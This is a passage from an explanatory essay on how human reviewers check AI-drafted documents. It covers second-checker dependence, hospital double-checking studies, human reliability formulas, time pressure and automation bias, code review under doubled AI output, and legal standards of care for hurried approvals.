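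The sudden absence of marks may also have helped the second inspectors. They saw 27 correct marks in the first 240 images and then none. The area they searched rose slightly in the last block, which Cymek attributes to the missing marks. In the robot experiment, 19 of 24 defects still had marks, so nothing looked unusual. A colleague who corrects six bad citations but misses two is more like the robot, because the six corrections make the check look thorough.

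### What makes a second checker slacken

Earlier experiments described by Cymek found larger effects. In two of them, which she ran with a colleague, participants checked the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while also doing two other tasks. Neither checker reduced their effort when the second could not see the first one's ratings. But second checkers who saw ratings from a nearly faultless partner checked far less and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into the other task they alone were responsible for. Even so, pairs in both experiments caught more defects than people working alone.

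An older laboratory study had people check a document for errors. Those who worked after a highly reliable checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while those who worked after a less reliable checker did not reduce their effort. In a study of materials testing, participants looked for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component. Some second inspectors were told that the first inspector was highly experienced, and others only that there had been a first inspector. Both groups did equally well, apparently because the supposed expert had found only 66% of the flaws and they could see this.

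Pairs who work at the same time may do worse than pairs who take turns. In one experiment, two people monitored an automated chemical plant together, and each checked the automation so much less that together they covered no more than one person would have alone.

These results are consistent with each other if second reviewers check less carefully mainly when they can see that the first checker is good and have other work waiting. The mammogram task had no competing work, and it was hard enough for people to feel that their help was needed. A partner signing an associate's brief between two meetings would be more likely to check less carefully. Deadlines have separate effects, which the next section covers.

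Taking less care after a good first check is partly sensible, since fewer errors remain to find. If the first checker misses 5% of errors and a distracted second checker misses 60% of those, 3% get through overall. If a poor first checker misses 34% and an attentive second checker misses 30% of those, about 10% get through. But second checkers can judge the first only by the errors they notice. When both miss an error, the second checker takes its apparent absence as evidence that the first check was good, so their confidence can grow while errors are getting through.

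### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers in a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

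The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for most medicines. The second nurse had to verify the order, the calculation and the prepared dose without hearing any of these details from the first. Of the 3,563 observed doses that needed such a check, only 36 (1%) got one. Another 3,296 got what researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse revealed some of these details, for example by naming the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

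Nurses made errors in about 72% of the doses they double-checked and 71% of those they did not. An error was any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except a mistake in timing, so these figures are not rates of harm. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers found no significant link between a required double-check and fewer or milder errors. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

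The result for optional checks was more encouraging. Policy did not require a double-check for 1,577 of the doses, mostly lower-risk medicines, but nurses chose to do one for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Almost all of these checks were primed too. They may have helped because a nurse who asks a colleague "does this dose look right to you?" has a particular doubt, and the colleague knows where to look. But nurses who asked for a check may also have been more careful in general.

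The Sydney study can't show whether independent checks work because they were so rare, and the direct evidence is thin. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check noticed planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 told to use a single check. Double-checking seemed to help, but two-thirds of the pairs told to do it still missed the errors. An older comparison, summarised in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. The researchers who ran it doubted that this difference mattered clinically.

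Other simulations show how the check itself can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* records 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the faulty step and passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically completed one of the seven parts of the double-check, though most would probably have described the medicine as checked.

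Koyama and colleagues' systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, of very uneven quality. The reviewers saw insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm, according to *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation. ISMP agrees that good studies are lacking but still recommends independent double-checks if hospitals use them selectively.

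The Sydney figures are compatible with both positions, because the hospital's policy called for an independent check but the check done on its wards was primed. Blinded second checks of AI drafts are likely to drift in the same way, since a remark from the first checker such as "I fixed the Henderson citation, the rest are fine" is enough to unblind the second.

### Formulas for dependence between checks

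Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear accidents have had to estimate, for example, how likely a second technician is to miss a valve that the first left closed by mistake. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sorts the dependence between such errors into five levels and gives a formula for each. Analysts still use these formulas widely.

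N is the second checker's miss rate when working alone. The formulas give the chance that the second checker misses an error the first checker missed.

| Dependence | Formula | Result if N is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 33.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 40% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 65% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The formulas work as if the second checker automatically repeats the first one's miss some fraction of the time and otherwise checks independently. That fraction is one in twenty with low dependence, one in seven with moderate dependence, and one in two with high dependence.

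Dependence on the first check limits what a careful second checker can achieve. Someone who misses 1% of errors when working alone will miss about 15% of the errors the first checker missed if dependence is moderate, and just over half if it is high. Beyond a certain point, an office gains more by making the second checker more independent than by finding a better one.

The experiments allow a rough test of the formulas. In the robot study, people working alone missed about 15% of the five defects. With N at 15%, moderate dependence predicts that the robot group would miss 27%, and high dependence predicts 58%. The group actually missed 34%, which is closer to the moderate prediction. In the mammogram experiment with visible marks, solo inspectors missed 64% of the last nine targets, and second inspectors missed 66%. That fits zero or low dependence, but moderate dependence predicts only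 69%, and 19 people in each group are too few to tell these levels apart.

The formulas are less precise than their fractions suggest. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that most of the handbook's error rates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the ranges around them are based on judgement. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the handbook's levels do not consistently cover the possible values of dependence. The robot result falls in the wide gap between repeating a miss one time in seven and repeating it half the time.

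The handbook also has no level for negative dependence, in which a miss by the first checker makes the second more likely to succeed. Reviews can be designed to produce this. If the first checker starts on page one and tires towards the end, a second checker who starts from the last page will be most alert where the first was least alert.

Swain and Guttmann expected their probabilities to be good enough to compare different arrangements and to make rough comparisons between plants. A reviewer should likewise use the formulas to compare two ways of organising a check, but can't use them to predict how many errors a particular office will let through.

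### Forty citations and two checkers

Suppose an AI-drafted brief contains 40 citations, and each has a 5% chance of being bad, meaning that the case does not exist or does not support the point. On average, two will be bad. The first checker misses 20% of bad citations, and the second, working alone, would miss 30%. The lawyer who signs wants to know the chance that at least one bad citation remains after both checks.

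The chance that a given citation is bad and the first checker misses it is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If the checks are independent, the second checker misses 30% of these, so the chance that a citation is bad and gets past both is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. The chance that this happens to none of the 40 citations is (1 − 0.003)^40, or about 89%, which leaves an 11% chance that at least one bad citation gets past both checkers.

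For the other levels of dependence, only the second checker's miss rate changes.

| Dependence | Second checker misses | One citation is bad and survives | At least one bad citation survives in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 0.30% | 11% |
| Low | 33.5% | 0.335% | 13% |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.40% | 15% |
| High | 65% | 0.65% | 23% |
| Complete | 100% | 1.00% | 33% |

Without any check, the chance of at least one bad citation would be about 87% (1 − 0.95^40). The first check alone reduces it to 33%. The bottom row shows the same figure because a second checker who repeats every miss adds nothing. An independent second check cuts the remaining risk by about two-thirds, but with high dependence, the same second reviewer spending the same hour cuts it by less than a third.

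With high dependence between the two checks, replacing a second checker who misses 30% of errors with one who misses 10% lowers the risk only from 23% to 20%. Keeping the original second checker but making the check independent lowers it to 11%.

Even 11% is high for a document that a lawyer certifies to a court. About one brief in nine would still contain a bad citation after two honest checks, neither especially careless. Much of the risk comes from the number of citations. A brief with ten citations and the same two independent checkers would have a 3% risk.

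The calculation assumes that an error in one citation doesn't make errors in others more likely, but AI errors often come in clusters. The brief in the *Lexos* case misused authority in eleven places. Suppose that one brief in five contains ten bad citations and the other four contain none, which gives the same average of two per brief. With independent checks, about 9% of all briefs would then keep at least one bad citation, slightly fewer than before. But the first checker would usually have found about eight bad citations in each affected brief. A brief with eight invented cases should be redrafted rather than passed on for a second check, whatever the second checker gets to see.

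### When to hide the first checker's findings

An office should hide the first checker's findings when the second check is meant to catch what the first one missed. The chemical-plant and document studies found that second checkers made less effort when they could see a reliable colleague's work. The blinded experiments found no such drop, even though participants knew that somebody else was doing the same task. This evidence comes from laboratories and mostly from small groups, but it consistently suggests that knowing a check took place does much less harm than seeing its results.

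Hiding the first check's findings makes less sense when the second reviewer's job is to judge them. If a program has flagged 12 of 40 citations as suspicious, someone needs the list to check those 12. But the list doesn't help much in finding errors the program missed. A second reviewer may do both jobs if they look for new errors first.

When either checker can raise a problem, two checkers raise more false alarms than one, so the harm a false alarm does also matters. Cymek cites a study of breast screening in the Netherlands in which radiologists who read the images without seeing a colleague's diagnosis detected marginally more cancers but also caused slightly more false alarms. A false alarm about a citation takes a few minutes to resolve in a legal database, but one about a patient can mean weeks of worry and an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital might therefore reasonably show the first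 reading to the second doctor in some cases where a law firm should not show the first check to its second reviewer.

Cymek also suggests letting trainee screeners see the marks of a fairly good but imperfect first inspector. Trainees would learn what targets look like from the marks, and would learn that their own search matters by finding targets the inspector had missed. Junior lawyers could learn to check AI-drafted briefs in the same way, as long as the office did not count their practice as the second check.

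One argument for passing the findings on is that the first checker may well work harder knowing that a colleague will see what they missed. In the experiment with visible marks, first inspectors, who knew that their partner would see their results, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. An office can keep this benefit without showing the findings to the second checker by telling the first checker that somebody will compare the two sets of findings afterwards, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

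Comparing the two lists also lets the signer estimate how many errors are left. Suppose the first checker finds four bad citations and the second, working blind, finds three, including two that the first also found. The second checker caught two of the first checker's four, so they probably catch about half of all the errors. Their three finds would then be half of about six bad citations. The two checkers found five different ones between them, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch a second time.

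With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and it is usually too low because errors that are hard for both checkers to find appear on neither list. It is still better than no estimate, but it depends on blinding the second checker to the first one's list. A second checker who had started from that list would have confirmed all four of its entries, and the same calculation would have produced an estimate of almost no remaining errors.

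*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, similarly recommends that the second nurse check the prepared dose directly against the original order and look at the first nurse's verification only afterwards. For an AI-drafted letter, this means opening the patient's chart before the pharmacist's marked-up copy.

The earlier advice to ask for the checker's marked-up list applies to a reviewer who intends to rely on the check and so needs to see what it found. A reviewer who intends to re-verify should leave the list closed until they have finished. A reviewer who will rely on the check for some items and test others can first ask which items the checker covered, to help decide where to spend a few minutes, and ask what the checker found only after finishing their own tests.

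The same order would suit the two people who must separately confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, though none of the experiments described here involved comparing faces. If the second person sees "match confirmed" beside the photographs, they may look for similarities and stop when they find some.

The second reviewer often sees the first checker's findings before anyone has thought about blinding, for example in margin comments or in a covering email that lists the replaced citations. The reviewer can still recover some independence by working from a clean copy and starting with the citations the first checker did not change, since any remaining citation error is either there or in a replacement.

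## How deadlines and workload change what reviewers catch

A reviewer who works from a clean copy, without the first checker's marks, still needs enough time to test it. A deadline may leave only a few minutes for one decision, while a heavy workload leaves a few minutes for each of many decisions. Most experiments have studied deadlines, because a researcher can impose one with an on-screen countdown. The evidence on workload comes mainly from company records, which show what checks reviewers stopped making but little about the errors they missed.

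### Ten seconds to judge a tumour sample

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because the test may miss a mutation if there are too few. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, then to judge the same images again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate in front of them. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

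An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI help, 38 (7%) replaced a correct first judgement with a wrong one after wrong advice. Nineteen of these were made under a countdown and 19 without one, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. It did seem to make the errors larger, as the estimates made under the countdown missed the true figure by 27.8 percentage points on average and the others by 19.4. But the errors in both groups varied widely, and with so few cases the gap could easily be chance.

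The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right or the expert had already been wrong. Among the estimates where bad advice could have overturned a correct judgement, the rate must have been higher. But the figure may also include changes the program didn't cause, because nobody judged the images twice without AI help. An expert who first wrote 24% might have written 27% two weeks later anyway, and the researchers would have attributed the change to the program if its estimate was also too high.

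On average, the program helped. Without it, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 points when they had no time limit and 15.3 points when they had ten seconds. With it, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. Hurried experts with the program were more accurate than unhurried experts without it, though some of the gain may come from practice, since the round with AI help always came second.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment to measure anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on the judgement of someone who has seen it. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's own earlier figure and the program's. A program estimate ten points higher went with a final estimate 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. A separate measure of reliance, on which 0 means ignoring the advice and 1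 means adopting it completely, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, which is unlikely to be chance. The pull was weaker, but still present, when the program's advice was worse than the expert's own first estimate.

More experienced experts relied on the program less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and on average experts were more confident with the program than without it. So a reviewer who feels surer of a draft after seeing the tool's answer may just be moving towards that answer.

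The two papers describe one experiment, so the second doesn't confirm the first. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of samples waiting, and seldom from a countdown on each one.

### Why studies of time pressure disagree

Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and three co-authors found in 2008 that people depended more on automation when short of time, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on it less. Findings on anchoring are also mixed. In one study, people predicting students' performance with AI help stayed closer to the AI's figure when they had less time. In another, on consumers' price judgements, time pressure made no significant difference to anchoring.

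Rosbach and colleagues conclude only that the effect may depend on the task or setting. Their experiment suggests two more specific explanations, but neither has direct experimental support.

Whether a study finds an effect of time pressure depends partly on what the researchers measure. In the pathology experiment, the program overturned 19 correct judgements with or without time pressure, so that count alone shows no effect. But reviewers relied on the program more under time pressure, as measured by how far their estimates moved towards its own. Experiments with yes-or-no decisions can miss small shifts that a percentage scale picks up.

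The second is how long the advice takes to use. In the pathology experiment, the program showed its estimate as a single number beside the image, which an expert with ten seconds left could read much faster than they could count cells. If a tool instead gives a page of reasoning, or answers after the person has formed a view, a hurried person may skip the advice and use their own judgement. People who approve AI drafts are more like the pathologists, since the draft is already on the screen and accepting it takes almost no time.

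Relying more on a tool under time pressure isn't always a mistake. A person with ten seconds may do well to trust one that is usually right. The title of a paper by Rice and his co-authors, *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains under Time Pressure*, also suggests that reliance can help.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Participants each saw ten tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly taken from each table. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Participants had to accept or reject each figure, and half also had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

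The people who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but mistakenly rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work apparently made people want to be surer before they objected, but it did not make them worse at judging the figures.

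That trade matters because wrongly accepting a figure usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A doctor who wrongly queries a correct dose wastes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, while a doctor who approves a wrong one may harm a patient. Yet approving an AI-drafted letter usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean rewriting a paragraph and phoning the ward. An office can reduce the work of rejecting by letting reviewers mark an item as wrong without having to fix it themselves.

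Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but the researchers also suspect that people were already trying hard and that the task limited their accuracy.

The types of error participants missed support this. They caught 82% of slips such as a confused digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions to count. A bonus can make someone look more carefully but can't teach them those rules, so an extra ten minutes may also be of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

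Early errors did not make people more alert either. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest, but the two groups did equally well on the other seven. Existing attitudes mattered more, since participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

More time seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. Average accuracy had almost no simple correlation with time spent. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, the slower ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

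### Whether warnings help

An easier remedy is to tell reviewers that the tool makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this with a medical task. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue, which determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The AI always gave the wrong answer for one kind of picture, which made up ten of the 60. The table shows how often people got those ten pictures wrong.

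| Experiment | What participants were told or given | Errors on the ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% |
| | AI advice, nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| Second, 198 people online | AI advice and a general warning about errors and bias | about 17% |
| | AI advice and no warning | about 30% |
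| Third, 243 people online | AI advice and the same general warning | 32% |
| | AI advice and no warning | 35% |
| | A general warning but no AI advice | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning roughly halves errors. The third repeated the second with a new group, and the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute see a benefit afterwards, when everyone worked alone. Warned participants then did about as well as people who had never had AI advice, while unwarned participants still made more errors. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other even then, so the benefit is uncertain.

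The results are worrying because the task was easy. People without AI advice got 96% of these pictures right in the third experiment, and nobody faced a deadline, yet people with advice got about a third of them wrong. They also knew that the AI was unreliable, though this didn't tell them which answers were wrong. More than 80% of those with AI advice in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

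Many AI tools show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. On this evidence, that line may do some good, but an employer can't count it as a check. A warning that names the kind of item the tool gets wrong might work better, because the reviewer would know where to look. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning.

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of code changes per engineer that the company accepted into its software each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

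The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Because the company had more developers by then, the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review.

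| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. It looks as if each person could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing, and the extra changes received a silent approval or no human review. The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

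Hurried approval is the more likely explanation for most of the shift, because there is no obvious reason why careful reviewers should find less to say about longer changes. Some silent approvals may still follow a careful check, since a reviewer can study a change for twenty minutes and find nothing wrong. The AI reviews may also have encouraged hurried approval, because people tend to check less carefully after a good first check.

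The company's experience fits other evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 paper, examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes each quarter. As signs of AI automation increased, the share of changes reviewed by a second person generally fell, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Changes with traces of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors instead of individual changes, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of it.

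Reviewers describe the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, most respondents reported more changes to review, and 61% called low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers at least a minor problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 27% of surveyed developers said they met subtly incorrect code about half the time or more. These are impressions, not measurements, and annoyed reviewers may be more willing to answer a survey, but the results agree with the company's logs.

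### Why steady revert rates prove little

When a change causes trouble, developers often revert it, or undo it with another change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. A manager could easily conclude from these results that the reviewers had kept up, or that the missing reviews had never been needed.

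Neither conclusion follows, because a revert records an error that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Code that works today but is hard to maintain doesn't trigger one, and neither does an undiscovered security hole. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Reviewers are among the people who notice faults, so when fewer of them look closely, reverts could stay flat even as errors accumulate.

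Even when the revert rate is steady, the number of bad changes that customers experience also grows with volume. If 2% of changes need reverting, a company that accepts 1,000 changes a month will have 20 bad ones. At 3.1 times the volume, it will have 62.

He and colleagues warn that people may have used AI for safer changes, which would keep the revert rate low even if checking got worse. They interpret the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out slower damage. That seems right, because they studied one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and had no data on outages or faults that customers reported.

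The company could get better evidence by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by having a second person review a random sample of approved changes in depth. Either method would measure missed errors directly, including those in changes nobody had complained about.

### Working out whether the checks fit into the day

A reviewer or manager can estimate whether proper checking is possible before any errors appear. The minutes needed each day are

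items × (minutes to check one + share found wrong × minutes to correct one)

and the minutes available are the number of reviewers multiplied by the time each has free for checking. People often leave out the correction time, although the emissions experiment suggests that extra work is exactly what discourages reviewers from objecting.

Suppose a group of hospital wards sends out 60 AI-drafted discharge letters a day, each with ten facts to check against the patient's chart. Participants in the emissions experiment took about 48 seconds per figure once they were used to the task. At that speed, checking a letter takes eight minutes, though a doctor who knows the patient may be faster and one who has to search several screens may be slower. Suppose also that six of the letters contain one wrong fact each, that a full check finds these errors, and that correcting a letter takes ten minutes.

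The wards then need 60 × 8 = 480 minutes for checking and 6 × 10 = 60 minutes for corrections, 540 in all. If three doctors have 90 minutes each, their combined 270 minutes is half of what they need.

The doctors could check 30 letters completely, which takes 240 minutes, and spend the other 30 minutes correcting the three wrong letters they would find on average. The other three wrong letters would go out uncorrected. Or they could check five of the ten facts in all 60 letters. This also takes 240 minutes and, if errors are equally likely in any fact, also finds three wrong letters and misses three on average. But the first option lets the doctors say which 30 letters they checked, while the second makes all 60 look checked when half the facts in each were not.

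To close the gap, the wards could assign six doctors instead of three, give each doctor three hours, or halve the number of letters. A program that reliably compared five of the ten facts would still leave the doctors 30 minutes short, because they would need 240 minutes for the other five and 60 minutes for corrections.

Wards with just enough time for an average day would fall behind on a busy one. With exactly 540 minutes available, they would be 135 minutes short on a day with 75 letters, such as the day before a holiday weekend. Somebody would then have to hold letters back or sign them unchecked.

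The same reasoning applies to the software company's records. If its reviewers had kept spending the same total time on reviewing and the same time on each change, the share of changes with a human review would have fallen from 89% to about 43% (89 × 1.5 / 3.1), but it fell only to 68%. Either reviewers spent more of their day reviewing or they spent less time on each change. The doubling of silent approvals suggests that shorter reviews explain much of the difference.

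The same calculation can be used to estimate, from an approval log, how many facts a reviewer had time to check. A doctor who approved 45 letters in a 90-minute session averaged two minutes on each. At 48 seconds a fact, that is enough time to check two or three of the ten facts in a letter. The log would still show that pace months later, when somebody has to decide whether the doctor or the hospital is responsible for a wrong dose.

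## The standard of care for rushed approvals

If a patient takes a wrong dose because a doctor approved a letter in two minutes, a court will compare that doctor with a reasonable doctor in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include time pressure, so the court may expect less of a doctor who had two minutes than of one who had twenty. But the court will also consider why the doctor had so little time. If the doctor caused the rush, could have foreseen it or could have ended it by asking for more time, the rush lowers the standard very little, if at all.

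### When an emergency changes what the law expects

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 9 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) covers people who face an unexpected emergency that requires a rapid response. They must still act as a reasonably careful person would, but the emergency is a circumstance to weigh in deciding whether they did. A choice that would be careless with three minutes to act can be reasonable with three seconds.

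Most of the cases on sudden emergencies involve cars. In 1990, a driver in Phoenix named Knutson swerved to avoid a car coming towards him in his own lane and hit Bruce Myhaver's pickup truck. The trial judge gave the jury a separate instruction on sudden emergencies, and the jury found for Knutson. In *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), the Arizona Supreme Court let the verdict stand but told judges to give that instruction only rarely. The ordinary test of reasonable care already takes an emergency into account, and jurors who hear a separate instruction may think it excuses more than it does.

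People who helped cause an emergency can't use it as an excuse. The Arizona court had acknowledged this limit in *Petefish by and Through Clancy v. Dawe* (1983). *CACI No. 452. Sudden Emergency*, the standard instruction California judges read to juries, sets the same limit, and one of the decisions it quotes confines the doctrine to drivers who face sudden, unexpected physical danger. A lawyer who starts checking a brief an hour before the deadline has helped cause the emergency, like a driver who was speeding when another car appeared. A deadline announced weeks earlier also isn't unexpected, and missing it seldom causes physical injury.

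Most hurried approvals of AI drafts therefore fall outside the emergency rule. The time a reviewer had can still count under the ordinary test, as it does under Rule 11. Solovy and colleagues list the time available for investigation among the factors judges weigh under that rule.

### Hospital doctors under pressure

English judges have thought about haste mostly in hospital cases, and two of the leading ones also involve an earlier check.

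Martin Wilsher was born almost three months early in 1978 and needed extra oxygen. A junior doctor put a monitoring tube into a vein instead of an artery, so the oxygen readings were falsely low. The junior doctor asked a more senior one, the registrar, to check the tube's position. The registrar looked at an X-ray, missed the mistake and later repeated it when he replaced the tube. The staff gave the baby too much oxygen, and he lost almost all his sight.

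In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the standard of care for hospital doctors depends on the post they occupy, whatever their experience. The junior doctor met that standard by asking the registrar to check, but the registrar did not meet it. Lord Justice Mustill added that when an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a mistake in one of them "should not lightly be taken as negligence". The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether oxygen had caused the patient's blindness.

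*Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust* (2015) concerns reliance on a colleague's assessment under time pressure. In January 2010, Mr Mulholland, who had an undiagnosed brain tumour, went to a hospital emergency department with spasms, weakness and a loss of control on his right side. The department saw up to 200 patients a day. A specialist stroke team examined him, found no stroke and sent him back to the emergency doctors. One of them, Dr Chong, read the team's notes, took his history, did some tests herself and consulted her registrar. She thought his heavy cannabis use might explain the symptoms and sent him home to see his family doctor within days.

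The judge, Mr Justice Green, held that Dr Chong had not been negligent. An emergency doctor could normally accept a specialist team's conclusion, since hospitals place such teams near emergency departments for that purpose. But he ruled out "blind or slavish subservience". If the earlier conclusion looked obviously wrong (a "barn door" error, in Dr Chong's words), the doctor might have to verify it. He also rejected the argument that she should have thought of a rare type of seizure, which the patient's lawyers and experts had identified after months of preparation. He thought the standard of care had to reflect that emergency doctors don't have "the luxury of long and mature consideration".

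The ruling is a good precedent for a hurried reviewer, but it leaves a large question open. The stroke team was right that Mulholland had not had a stroke, so the judge did not have to decide whether Dr Chong would have been to blame for relying on a wrong answer. His reasoning suggests that she would not have been to blame unless the error was obvious. She had also done some checking herself, unlike a reviewer who signs after reading the word "checked".

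Judges are less forgiving about basic steps. In *FB v Rana & Anor* (2015), the High Court rejected a claim over a junior emergency doctor who had sent home a baby with meningitis. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2017 because the doctor had failed to find out what had alarmed the parents enough to bring the child in. Taking a history is a core skill, and the law expects it even of junior doctors. Checking the patient's allergies is probably a similarly basic step for someone reviewing an AI-drafted letter.

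A heavy workload may also excuse a department's delay, but not a false statement. Mondaq's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services and NHS Trust* reports that in 2015 a trial judge accepted evidence that a hospital was busy when it was slow to assess a man with a head injury. A receptionist had told the man that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour, and he left before anyone assessed him. In 2018 the Supreme Court held the hospital liable for the misleading information, since giving a correct estimate would have been no harder. Similarly, a reviewer may not have time to compare a letter with the chart, but leaving out the words "checked against chart" takes no extra time.

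### An urgent scan

Suppose a patient arrives at three in the morning with a suspected stroke, and an AI program reports no bleeding on the brain scan. If a clot is blocking an artery, a clot-dissolving drug works better the sooner the patient gets it, but the drug may kill a patient who is bleeding. The emergency doctor approves the report and gives the drug without waiting for a radiologist, but the patient did have a bleed.

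Of the three cases, this is the strongest for expecting less of the reviewer, because nobody in the hospital created the rush and waiting could itself have caused harm. But the doctor can't claim to have been surprised as Knutson was, because emergency departments treat strokes every week. A court would ask what a competent emergency doctor does in those few minutes, which presumably includes opening the scan. Missing a large bleed that any doctor in that post would recognise is a barn door error, but missing a faint one that only a specialist would see probably is not.

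Mr Justice Green's reasons don't transfer neatly to a program, because he approved of reliance among professionals who each had a duty to the patient. A hospital could reply that it bought the program for the same reason it employs a stroke team, to give emergency doctors an answer they can use. That seems a reasonable argument for excusing the doctor, but it also makes the hospital responsible for having tested the program.

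The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem when it decides which medical software to regulate as a device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its guidance, the FDA takes the position that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

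When the FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, it kept its position on time-critical decisions but relaxed other parts. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device requirements against some programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images even when there is no hurry, so the position on time-critical decisions matters more for a program that works from the patient's record, such as one that recommends immediate treatment for a severe infection.

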